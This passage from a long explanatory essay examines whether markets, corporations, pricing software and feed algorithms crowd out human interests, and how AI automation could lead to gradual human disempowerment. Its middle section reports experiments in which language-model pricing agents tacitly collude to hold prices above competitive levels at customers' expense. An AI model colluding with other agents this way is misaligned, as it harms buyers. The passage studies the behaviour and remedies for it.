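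Greater capability can also increase the number of things a goal leaves out. Wang and Huang point out that an agent with more tools can combine them in more ways, and each combination can go wrong. Ten tools form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. If the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of pairs checked falls towards zero. But many pairs may be harmless, and automated checks might keep up with the growing number.

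One way to limit the pressure is a "quantiliser", which picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options and its goal wrongly ranks a disaster first. A full optimiser always chooses the disaster, while a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth does so 1 per cent of the time. The quantiliser's average score is lower, however. An optimiser without rivals can tolerate that, but a firm or state in a multipolar trap may lose ground to others that accept the risk of disaster.

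## Do corporations and markets already behave this way?

Several writers argue that corporations and markets are already powerful optimisers that neglect what people value. Others think the comparison with AI misleads more than it helps. There is also direct evidence from how firms set prices and how social media companies choose what to show people.

### Corporations as "slow AI"

In his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross describes corporations as "very slow AIs". A company is legally a person, has goals, and can outlive everyone who works for it. Whether its stated goal is to make electric cars or beer, it must also make money, or it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger company. It usually makes money by pursuing its stated goal, but sometimes it can do better by changing its surroundings, as car makers did when they lobbied for laws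 that favoured drivers. Stross counts the roughly 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of the effort to sell cars.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields because its task is to pick strawberries. Chiang says such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Executives have this ability, but he thinks capitalism trains them to let the market decide what "good" means. He concludes that technology billionaires fear a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves, and that people should worry about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon instead.

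Alexander accepted the similarity but rejected this conclusion in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He points out that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise know what people value and have no incentive to act on it. If corporations and AI systems share a mechanism, the behaviour of corporations can hardly show that AI is safe.

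The philosopher Nick Land holds the most extreme version of the view. Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes a 1993 essay in which Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Land sees commerce and industry as speeding each other up in a loop that has no purpose beyond its own growth, with humanity as a temporary host. This is hard to disprove, because an economy that grew by giving customers what they wanted would look much the same from outside as one that grew for its own sake.

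### Firms are made of people

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's Arbital article responding to such comparisons, argues that firms are too weak and too human to be a good model of a superintelligent AI. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because many people can divide up the work. Groups gain much less when the work is hard to divide. In 2010, for example, Microsoft could not have played Go much better by pooling its employees' ideas than by letting its best player choose the moves. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that this is why employees can often see a better plan than the one their company is following. A firm is also limited by how fast its staff can think, and it can't redesign their brains.

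AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly concludes that corporations come closest to what Bostrom calls "collective superintelligence", though he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

People inside a firm also have their own interests. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with a badly chosen goal turns humanity into paperclips. Nobody who works at a firm, even a tobacco company, would agree to be turned into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of being prosecuted. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, for example, shareholders would get most of the benefit, while the managers who arranged it would risk prison. Every firm also has to deal with governments, customers and other firms that are at least as clever as it is.

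These are strong reasons not to treat a corporation as a small superintelligence. They are weaker as a reply to the crowding-out argument, because a firm doesn't need to be very intelligent to pollute a lake. The fact that firms often fail doesn't weaken the argument much either. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 today. Firms are poor at preserving themselves, but selection works through failure, so a market can be a stronger optimiser than any of the firms in it.

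The analogy shows that an organisation can neglect something all its members care about, but not how likely an AI system is to do the same or how far it would go. Most of the restraints on Yudkowsky's list depend on human staff, and might not survive in a firm that no longer needed people.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software is a good test case because it is built to pursue profit with little human involvement. It became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, when they already had to report their prices to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used that database to study what happened to margins, the gap between what a station charges and what it pays.

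No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour (summarised in Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

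Margins might have risen anyway at the stations that bought the software. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for encouragement from the brand's headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasting alone should also have raised margins at stations with no rivals and at those that were the only adopters in their market.

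A likely reason is speed. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each makes €100. One cuts its price by a cent and attracts all the customers. It makes €180 a day until its rival matches the cut, after which both make €90. If the rival takes a day to respond, the station that cut its price gains €80, which eight days of lower profits cancel out. If the rival responds in 15 minutes, the gain is 83 cents and disappears in about two hours. Once both stations know this, neither has much reason to cut. Assad and colleagues found that stations in fully automated markets became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

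A 40 per cent rise in margins means a much smaller percentage rise in price. If the margin were 10 cents a litre, the price would rise by 4 cents. The researchers could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company broke the law.

### Rents in the United States

American landlords have used similar software since about 2005. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that one company, RealPage, now has more than 80 per cent of the market. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House, 2024) estimated that a RealPage algorithm helps set the rent of nearly one in four flats in apartment buildings. Because competing landlords use the same product and pool their data in it, tenants and regulators have accused RealPage of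 running something close to a cartel.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared records of which management companies used rent-pricing software with rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Users of the software cut rents in downturns and raised them in recoveries, as a landlord who followed the market closely would do in any case. To look for coordination, the researchers modelled how tenants choose flats and tested different assumptions about landlords' behaviour. The model fitted the data better when it assumed that landlords with the same software maximised their joint profits. If that model is right, coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million flats, or about $1.26 billion a year.

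That estimate depends on the model, and high rents can have other causes. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that sharing information can change prices even when every landlord is still competing.

Prices can also rise because the software is too simple. Suppose two landlords each let 100 − 2p + r flats, where p is their own rent and r is the other's, and running costs are zero. A landlord who raises the rent by 1 loses two tenants if the other does nothing, but only one if the other does the same. If they compete, both rents settle at about 33. But suppose the two rents have happened to rise and fall together, and one landlord's software uses only that landlord's own past rents and lettings. It will estimate that each increase of 1 loses only one tenant, and will recommend a rent of 50, which is what a single owner of both buildings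 would charge.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, prove that rents can start moving together like this even if the firms begin by trying out prices independently. In their model, prices end up above the competitive level whenever the firms start from similar enough prices on the same side of it. With two firms, this covers at least a quarter of the possible starting points. Prices also ended up above the competitive level in their simulations of the Boston rental market. No landlord in this model threatens, punishes or even observes a rival, so tenants can pay inflated rents without any conspiracy, and high rents alone are poor evidence of one.

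### Language models as price setters

Firms have begun to build pricing tools on language models, and researchers have tested how such tools behave in simulated markets. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They were told to maximise long-run profit and could see past prices but could not communicate. Prices rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, and sometimes reached what a monopolist would charge. When the researchers inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes, that agent set higher prices.

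In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated this with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got a weaker result. When the instructions stressed protecting profits, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent went above the monopoly price. When the instructions encouraged experiments and mentioned that undercutting wins sales, only 29 per cent ended above the competitive price.

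Most earlier experiments gave every firm the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) varied the mix across four firms, using cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Each of 11 line-ups played 20 games of 200 rounds. A firm that undercut the monopoly price could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. Even so, four Claude firms captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four Gemini firms 72 per cent, and DeepSeek firms 24 per cent. GPT firms captured none, because they raised their prices so much that they lost customers.

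Mixing models made no significant difference on average, though the market with one firm using each model was less collusive than the average single-model market. No market with two or more GPT firms stabilised. Lee set the models to do as little reasoning as possible, so stronger versions might coordinate better or find cleverer ways to undercut each other.

The way a firm uses a model also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high if they chose a new price every round after seeing the full history, including their rivals' prices. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only about every 25 rounds drifted towards the competitive price when they played one another. Language models can therefore collude, but the collusion is fragile because it can depend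 on the model, the wording of the instructions and what the agents can see.

### Too much competition or too little

For petrol stations, a price war is a multipolar trap like the one fish farmers face on the lake. But the farmers' pact to filter harms nobody, while a pact between stations to keep prices high takes money from drivers, who are better off if the price war continues.

Lee's simulated market shows how much competition can be worth to buyers. Each unit costs 1 to make.

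| | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers who go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.33 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Monopoly | 2.05 | 0.20 | 24% |

The monopoly price is higher for buyers and leads almost a quarter of them to buy nothing, although many of those people would pay more than the product costs to make.

The remedies differ too. Another fish farm without a filter would make the lake dirtier, but Garra found that adding another seller was the most effective way to lower prices. It worked better than making firms pay expected damages for overcharging, which brought prices close to the competitive level, and much better than a warning in the agents' instructions.

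The pricing studies therefore show only the first step of the crowding-out argument, that systems aimed at profit will make it at customers' expense when they can. They don't show that competition eliminates firms that hold back. If anything, collusion gives firms extra profit, which they could spend on better wages or cleaner production, though nothing obliges them to.

Competition between algorithms can also work well for customers. Bichler and colleagues ran every pairing of seven standard pricing algorithms, none of them a language model. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended up near the competitive price. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to get there, which would take more than a year even if they changed prices every minute. Stross's own list of corporate optimisers includes the rocket company SpaceX, which has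 made space launches cheaper in order to sell more of them.

### What feeds promote and what users want

Social media companies sell advertising, so they profit from users' attention. Stross traces this to the mid-1990s, when websites that could not easily charge for each page turned to advertising. Companies compete for the 168 hours in each user's week, and threats and horrors hold people's attention as readily as pleasant things do. A feed that ranks posts by engagement, such as clicks and replies, therefore relies on a proxy that is subject to Goodhart's law.

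In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far the proxy departs from what users want. In early 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users tweets that the platform's algorithm had picked for them, along with the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked what they thought of each. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest tweets, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not among political tweets.

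This is evidence of a proxy that works moderately well in general but fails on an important subject. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, there was less anger and hostility, but the ranking tended to favour views that users already held. Stated wishes are also a proxy, and someone who asks for agreeable posts may not be better informed by reading them.

A later field experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile political content people saw over ten days changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect on each person was small, but a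 platform applies its ranking to hundreds of millions of people.

It is less clear whether the underlying problem is too much competition or too little. In a multipolar trap, a platform that showed calmer posts might lose users' time to a more gripping rival. Chiang would blame a lack of competition, since a dominant platform can displease its users without losing them. Both could be true if platforms compete fiercely for attention but users find it hard to leave because their friends are there.

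### Firms under rules

Governments have often forced firms to consider things other than profit. In the 1930s, indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional extras on a car. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars in the 1970s had no crumple zones. Stross credits regulation for the change, and adds that governments banned leaded petrol and the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. These rules applied to every manufacturer, so no firm lost ground to rivals by complying.

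Stross also describes two ways regulation fails. Regulators need expertise, so they recruit from the industry they oversee and may end up serving it. Rules can arrive too late. In 2011, the European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that track them. The rule would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but by 2011 companies had other ways to track people.

Pricing software is also hard to police because competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between firms. American courts condemn ordinary price-fixing automatically, but *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) recounts that the court in the RealPage case chose a more demanding test that weighs a practice's actual effects. The court noted that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and did not always leave the decision to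 the algorithm. There may be no agreement at all where algorithms learn to keep prices high without any contact between firms.

Regulators can, however, examine an algorithm in ways they can't examine an executive's mind. Clark and Ershov suggest running pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, to see whether it punishes rivals for cutting prices. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that such a test would have to reproduce how the firm uses the software, including what data the software receives. Regulators would also have to decide whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. A rule that punished only the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that profited most.

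## Do limited resources hold optimisers back?

A firm with high margins can afford to be generous, and so can a rich society. People who find this reassuring often conflate it with two other limits on optimisation: exhausted workers produce less, and nothing can grow for ever in a finite universe. Technology affects each of the three differently.

### Spare resources and the dream time

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that wealth now protects people from their mistakes, so they can live long and happily while doing things that help them neither survive nor reproduce. They put more time and energy into leisure and charity than poorer people could, and they have far fewer children than they could afford. Hanson calls much of this behaviour delusion, but the economic argument doesn't depend on that judgement, since a concert may be well worth attending even if it helps nobody survive.

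This slack lasts only while output keeps up with the number of people sharing it. Suppose an island's harvest can keep 1,000 people alive and only 500 live there. Each has twice what they need, so most of their children survive and the population grows until hunger stops it at 1,000. If a better plough then doubles the harvest, the islanders are comfortable again until their population reaches 2,000. This is the Malthusian mechanism, and it also works in reverse. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), cites evidence that when repeated plagues halved England's population, the survivors' living standards roughly doubled.

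*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) accepts Malthus's logic that population will outgrow resources if population grows exponentially, resources grow only by a fixed amount each year, and enough time passes. But those premises have failed for the past two centuries, partly because richer families chose to have fewer children.

Hanson replies that fast-growing groups, such as the Hutterites, will eventually make up most of the population if their children keep the same habits. Szabo (2009), in *Staving off cosmic Malthus*, suggests that culture may prevent this by continuing to evolve faster than genes and giving people new reasons to have small families. He acknowledges that this could fail, because minds that run on computers might reproduce and evolve as quickly as culture does.

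### Why copying uses up slack faster than births

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes Hanson's estimate that the average income is about twenty times subsistence. If total output stayed fixed, a population that doubled every 25 years would reduce the average income to subsistence in about 108 years, because a factor of twenty is only 4.3 doublings.

Extra people also work, so output would rise. But land, energy and machinery don't increase just because the number of workers does. Suppose output grows with the square root of the number of workers. Four times as many workers then produce twice as much, and each has half the income. For income to fall to a twentieth, the population must grow 400-fold. That is 8.6 doublings, which would take about 216 years at 25 years per doubling. If workers could be copied like files and their number doubled every month, the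 same fall would take less than nine months.

This calculation ignores the hardware. Every copy needs a computer to run on, and nobody can double the world's supply of computers in a month. Copying also doesn't lower incomes if output grows as fast as the number of copies. Even so, the limit on population growth is now how fast factories can build machines, rather than the twenty years or so it takes to raise a child.

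Copying would also drive the wage of Hanson's contract lawyers down to the cost of running a copy, which needs only computing hardware and electricity. If those cost a dollar an hour, contract law would pay about a dollar an hour, too little for a human lawyer to live on. Smaller families would not help, because the number of human births does not affect the number of copies. Uploads do not exist, but companies can already copy AI programs in this way.

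In a reply to Hanson for Econlib (2009), Caplan suggests that "subsistence" in a rich future might mean only that the average person could afford to raise no more than two children. Entertainment, art and science could still be plentiful, and anyone willing to have one child fewer could buy a great deal of fun. This is persuasive for people who own something, because they can choose to spend it differently, but it offers little reassurance to a copied mind that spends its whole wage renting the computer it runs on.

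### Tired workers and tireless ones

Spare resources protect people because competitors can use some of them on things that don't help them compete, but the limits of the human body protect people even when there is nothing to spare. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* gives the example of a slave owner who cares only about profit. If he gives his slaves no food or sleep, they soon produce less, so the profit motive alone keeps him from treating them as badly as possible.

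Suppose a worker who works h hours a day produces 20 − h units an hour on average, because long days are tiring. Daily output is then h(20 − h). Now suppose a drug halves the effect of tiredness, so daily output becomes h(20 − h/2).

| Hours worked a day | Daily output | Daily output with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | 102 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 14 | 84 | 182 |
| 20 | 0 | 200 |

Without the drug, an employer who cares only about output chooses a ten-hour day. Tiredness spares the worker a fourteen-hour day, but it doesn't help a worker who would prefer six hours, because it protects only the rest that increases output. With the drug, the employer's best choice is twenty hours. In a society with slack or good labour laws, the drug might let everyone produce more in less time and go home early, but under fierce competition it takes away most of the rest that tiredness used to guarantee.

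Copying could remove even the remaining four hours of sleep, because an upload could begin every shift from a recording made after a good night's rest.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala extends this reasoning to almost everything people value about themselves. Fish that move into dark caves lose their sight over thousands of years because eyes use energy and no longer help them survive. He thinks many human traits could disappear in a similar way once technology removes the limits that preserve them. For example, people keep inconvenient desires because they can't edit them, and do their own thinking because they can't hand it all over to software. In Spiegelman's test-tube experiment, a virus's RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 over 74 generations of copying. There was a limit to how short the RNA could become, but it preserved only what was needed for copying.

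The extreme result is an economy Bostrom describes, in which uploads outsource one mental task after another until no conscious mind is left to enjoy what the economy produces. Scarcity would speed this up if conscious minds needed more energy or hardware than unconscious programs doing the same work. But if conscious thought is the most efficient way to deal with new situations, scarcity would protect it, just as workers' tiredness protects the ten-hour day. Nobody knows which is true. The same doubt applies to humour and play, which Bostrom thinks could give way to endless drudgery. Playful minds may have better ideas, so even a ruthless employer might allow some play, though perhaps less than the worker would like.

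Sotala expects every attempt to prevent these losses to fail, and says humanity could vanish within his lifetime. This goes far beyond his evidence. A reader of the essay pointed out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction, and cave fish are a poor guide to how fast people would give up traits they can choose to keep. The essay does show why bodily limits are an unreliable defence: they protect a trait only while it is useful, and it can stop being useful without anyone attacking it.

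### How long can growth continue?

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years becomes

1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁶

times as large. Our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁶ economies the size of today's. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, used a faster rate, with output doubling every 15 years, and got a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2 per cent growth would pass one present-day world economy per atom after about 8,200 years, which is less time than people have farmed.

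A natural objection is that value can grow without using more matter, since a better film takes no more atoms than a worse one. Hanson considers unlimited luxury in virtual reality, but doubts that people would value it so many times more highly than what they have now. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* reprinted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he restricts the claim to value for minds like ours. So the argument doesn't prove a limit on every conceivable kind of value, but anyone who expects growth to continue for 10,000 years has to explain what could be 10⁸⁶ times better than what we have now.

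Even vastly better storage technology would postpone the limit by only a few thousand years if growth continued at 2 per cent a year. Szabo speculates that a civilisation could store information in light instead of atoms, and that turning the sun's matter into photons might provide 10⁹⁷ bits. That is 10⁴⁰ times as much as the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms could store at one bit each. Growth at 2 per cent uses up each factor of ten in 116 years and the whole improvement in about 4,650 years.

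Settling space doesn't remove the limit either. Even if settlers travelled at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000, that volume would become eight times as large, while an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would become about 400 million times as large.

Growth must therefore slow down, but copying doesn't have to slow down at the same time. Incomes hold up while output grows as fast as the number of workers. Once output stops growing, further copying divides a fixed total among more workers. The end of growth leads to poverty only if nobody can stop the copying, because if the number of workers also stopped growing, everyone could stay rich without further growth.

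The economy could also reach these limits much sooner than it would at 2 per cent growth. Karnofsky calculates that it would do so within 20 years if copied minds or advanced AI made it double every month. Whether growth that fast is possible is an open question, and the shortage of hardware is a good reason to doubt it.

Energy figures suggest that the laws of physics would not stop an optimiser before it did much harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which energy use grows tenfold every century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth in less than 350 years. Energy use would then be roughly 3,000 times today's, while capturing the sun's entire output would allow about 30 trillion times today's. If an optimiser stopped growing because it ran out of land, it would already have taken all the fields and forests.

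### Memory chips and the price of phones

A limit on total resources can make matters worse for people, because one party's gain must then be another's loss. In a mild example already under way, AI data centres need large amounts of memory from the same factories that supply phones and laptops. IDC (2025), a market research firm, called this a "zero-sum game", since each silicon wafer used to make memory for an AI processor is unavailable for a mid-range phone or a laptop.

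According to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. In December 2026, IDC forecast that the average price of a smartphone would rise as a result, by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. Together, these increases would make the average phone about 50 per cent more expensive than in 2025. Shipments would fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027.

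Poorer buyers bear most of this. In 2025, manufacturers shipped 533 million phones costing less than $200, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reported that memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year and that makers of the cheapest phones, who already had tiny margins, were dropping those models. It forecast that shipments in emerging markets would fall by more than 20 per cent in 2026. Apple's shipments, by contrast, should barely change.

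The average price exaggerates what any one buyer pays. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no model becomes more expensive. If a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $600, the average is $375. If it stops selling three of the cheap ones, the average rises to $471. But IDC also expects every major brand to charge 10 to 30 per cent more for individual models. Someone with $150 to spend is worse off when a phone is withdrawn than when its price rises.

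The main buyers of this memory, according to Fierce Sensors, are Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. These companies are run by people who expect customers to pay for AI services, and no AI system is bidding on its own account. None of the companies wants poor people to go without phones, but they will pay more for the memory than someone with $150 to spend on a phone can.

Sellers also cause part of the scarcity by choice. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, dominate the market, and IDC (2026) described supply in June as "more controlled than constrained", because manufacturers were holding back capacity and letting prices rise. More competition between them would help phone buyers, as it would help drivers at German petrol stations. New factories will also help, but IDC expects their output to go to AI and servers first, with no relief before the second half of 2028.

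The memory shortage is therefore temporary, and people who can't afford a new phone may still benefit from AI in other ways. Land and sunlight are different, because no factory can make more of them. If AI-run businesses outbid farmers for fields, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, high food prices would not create more land.

### Who owns what when growth stops

Scarcity does not hurt everyone. Caplan advises people who worry about other families' high birth rates to invest in land and other assets that gain value as the population grows. A family that owns 1 per cent of the farmland will still own 1 per cent after the rest of the population has grown a hundredfold, and it will be able to charge more rent. Its descendants would be greatly outnumbered, but they would not have to become poorer or die out.

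One of Caplan's readers replied that a vast, poor majority would not leave such a family's wealth alone for long, even in a peaceful democracy. The same would happen to a small human minority whose land and savings depended on institutions that others controlled.

Limits therefore do not reliably stop optimisation from crowding out human interests. Spare resources delay it, and bodily needs rule out only those sacrifices that would also leave the optimiser worse off. Physical limits end growth, but competition for a fixed total can then begin to make people poorer. Most people own little land and live on their wages, so they would feel this long before all the available matter was used up.

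## What ties markets and governments to human interests, and could automation cut the tie?

Markets and governments might be safer than other optimisers because they need people. A bakery has to sell bread that people like and pay its bakers enough to keep them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and, in a democracy, voters. On this view, competition protects human interests because firms and politicians succeed by serving people.

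### A coffee plantation's reasons to behave

Alexander grants this point in *Meditations on Moloch*, with the example of an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans. Its owners compete fiercely and would sacrifice almost anything for an advantage. But if the coffee gets worse, the Americans stop buying it, and if conditions get worse, the workers leave. Competition even encourages the owners to look for cheap ways to please customers and workers.

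He then describes four ways the tie can break. The owners might discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without them knowing why. A baby boom might leave five workers competing for each job, so the owners can cut wages. The plantation might destroy the habitat of a rare bird that neither workers nor customers care about. Or somebody might invent a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people can, and the owners would dismiss all the workers. The owners are equally greedy in all four cases, but they no longer need to please somebody in order to make money.

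Advertising and addiction also loosen the tie, because they change what people buy without making them better off. A slot machine can make money by keeping a gambler playing until he has lost his rent. Elections suffer from uninformed voting. Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate's policies would be worth $1,000 to her. Finding out which candidate is better is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so politicians can often win with slogans. But if she cares about other people, and the policies are worth $1,000 to each of 100 million citizens, her vote is worth $10,000 on average, which would justify many evenings of reading about the candidates.

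Even weak ties can matter a lot. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Voters may know little about agricultural policy, but they notice when people are starving. Other problems can be temporary, since governments can ban a pesticide or protect a bird, and baby booms end. Automation is more worrying because once robots work better than people, their owners may never need workers again.

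### The ascended economy

Alexander takes this idea to its limit in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to football practice.

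The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change makes business sense. Later an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing even though nobody wanted anything it produced.

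In the simplest version, one firm makes mining robots out of steel and another uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose ten robots can produce 120 tonnes of steel before they wear out, and building ten new ones takes 100 tonnes. The two firms can then grow by 20 per cent per cycle, or about sixfold in ten cycles, without any human customers.

Alexander himself doubts that such a loop would form. The first firms had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those firms, and so on, so every chain of sales should end with a human buyer. Somebody must also own the firms, and owners usually want to spend some of their profits. A rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but it is hard to see why they would.

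He thinks it could still happen by accident, if each firm in a long chain served the next one slightly badly. Suppose 100 firms stand between a mine and the final customer, and each meets 99 per cent of its buyer's real needs. The chain as a whole would then meet only 37 per cent of the customer's needs. At 95 per cent per firm, it would meet less than 1 per cent. This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because buyers can change suppliers, and a mine whose ore contributes to nothing that people will pay for should eventually lose its income.

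Competition is a more plausible cause than accident. A pair of firms that reinvests all its steel will outgrow a pair whose owners sell some of it to pay for yachts, just as the single-minded settlers outgrew the music-loving ones. But the owners of the faster-growing pair will presumably want yachts eventually too, so the loop leaves people out only if those owners never get to spend their returns.

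Alexander also worries that governments would be unable to regulate automated firms. If a government banned a ride-hailing company, a programmer could release software that did the same job, took payment in cryptocurrency and rewarded anyone who lent it computing power. Arresting the programmer would not stop the service. Still, he calls the scenario speculative and did not expect it to happen, mainly because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone could build an economy around it.

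### Being in charge and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues make a less extreme argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that does not require a closed loop. They distinguish explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit alignment that arises because institutions need people to function.

The mayor of a factory town might repair the roads because residents would otherwise vote him out, which is explicit control. He might also do it because the factory would close if its workers moved away, which is implicit alignment. If the factory no longer needs workers, residents can still vote, but the mayor has one less reason to listen to them.

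| | Explicit control | Implicit alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Customers choose what to buy | Firms need workers who are healthy, trained and willing |
| Culture | People choose what to read and watch | Ideas that ruin their followers have trouble spreading |
| State | Voters can replace the government | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both implicit alignment and explicit control. It would remove implicit alignment by doing the work that people do now. People would formally keep explicit control, but they may find it harder to use if they no longer understand the decisions they are supposed to control.

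### Economy, culture and the state

In the economy, the change could start with ordinary cost-cutting. For example, an insurance company uses AI to process claims because it is cheaper than staff. It then lets the AI set prices because human managers are too slow, and later lets it decide which businesses to buy. Companies that insist on human approval lose customers to those that don't. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

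Culture could change as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and become their friends and advisers. In the past, beliefs that stopped people from working or having children usually stayed rare. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. If machines did the work, a society could stay rich while its culture became worse for the people in it. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that rejects much of the paper it responds to, accepts this point.

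In government, politicians might ask AI for advice, then let it draft laws, and eventually rely on it to tell them what the law is. The state would also come to depend on taxes from AI companies and need fewer people in its offices and army. This could make a government harder to remove. In 1917, the Russian Tsar lost power within days after soldiers sent to suppress protests in Petrograd joined the protesters, which machines would do only if somebody had designed them to.

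Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbyists and favourable media coverage. People who grow attached to AI companions may vote against restricting them. A state funded by AI profits has a reason to encourage more automation.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people's influence over the economy and over the state each starts at 100 points, and automation removes 1 point from each every year. People would lose all their influence in a century. Now suppose that every year each also loses a tenth of what the other has lost so far. Each would then lose 16 points in the first ten years, 57 in the first twenty, and all 100 within 26.

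*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only this kind of feedback, which makes losses worse, and leave out feedback that counteracts them. People who see their influence shrinking may strike, form new parties or demand bans. They may also act before the losses arrive, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. In the invented example, if people also won back a fifth of their losses each year, the loss would never exceed 10 points.

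This is a serious objection, because small differences in the strength of the reaction determine whether the loss is nearly total or mild. It would be less serious if automation also made people less able to push back, for instance because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work.

### What oil states show

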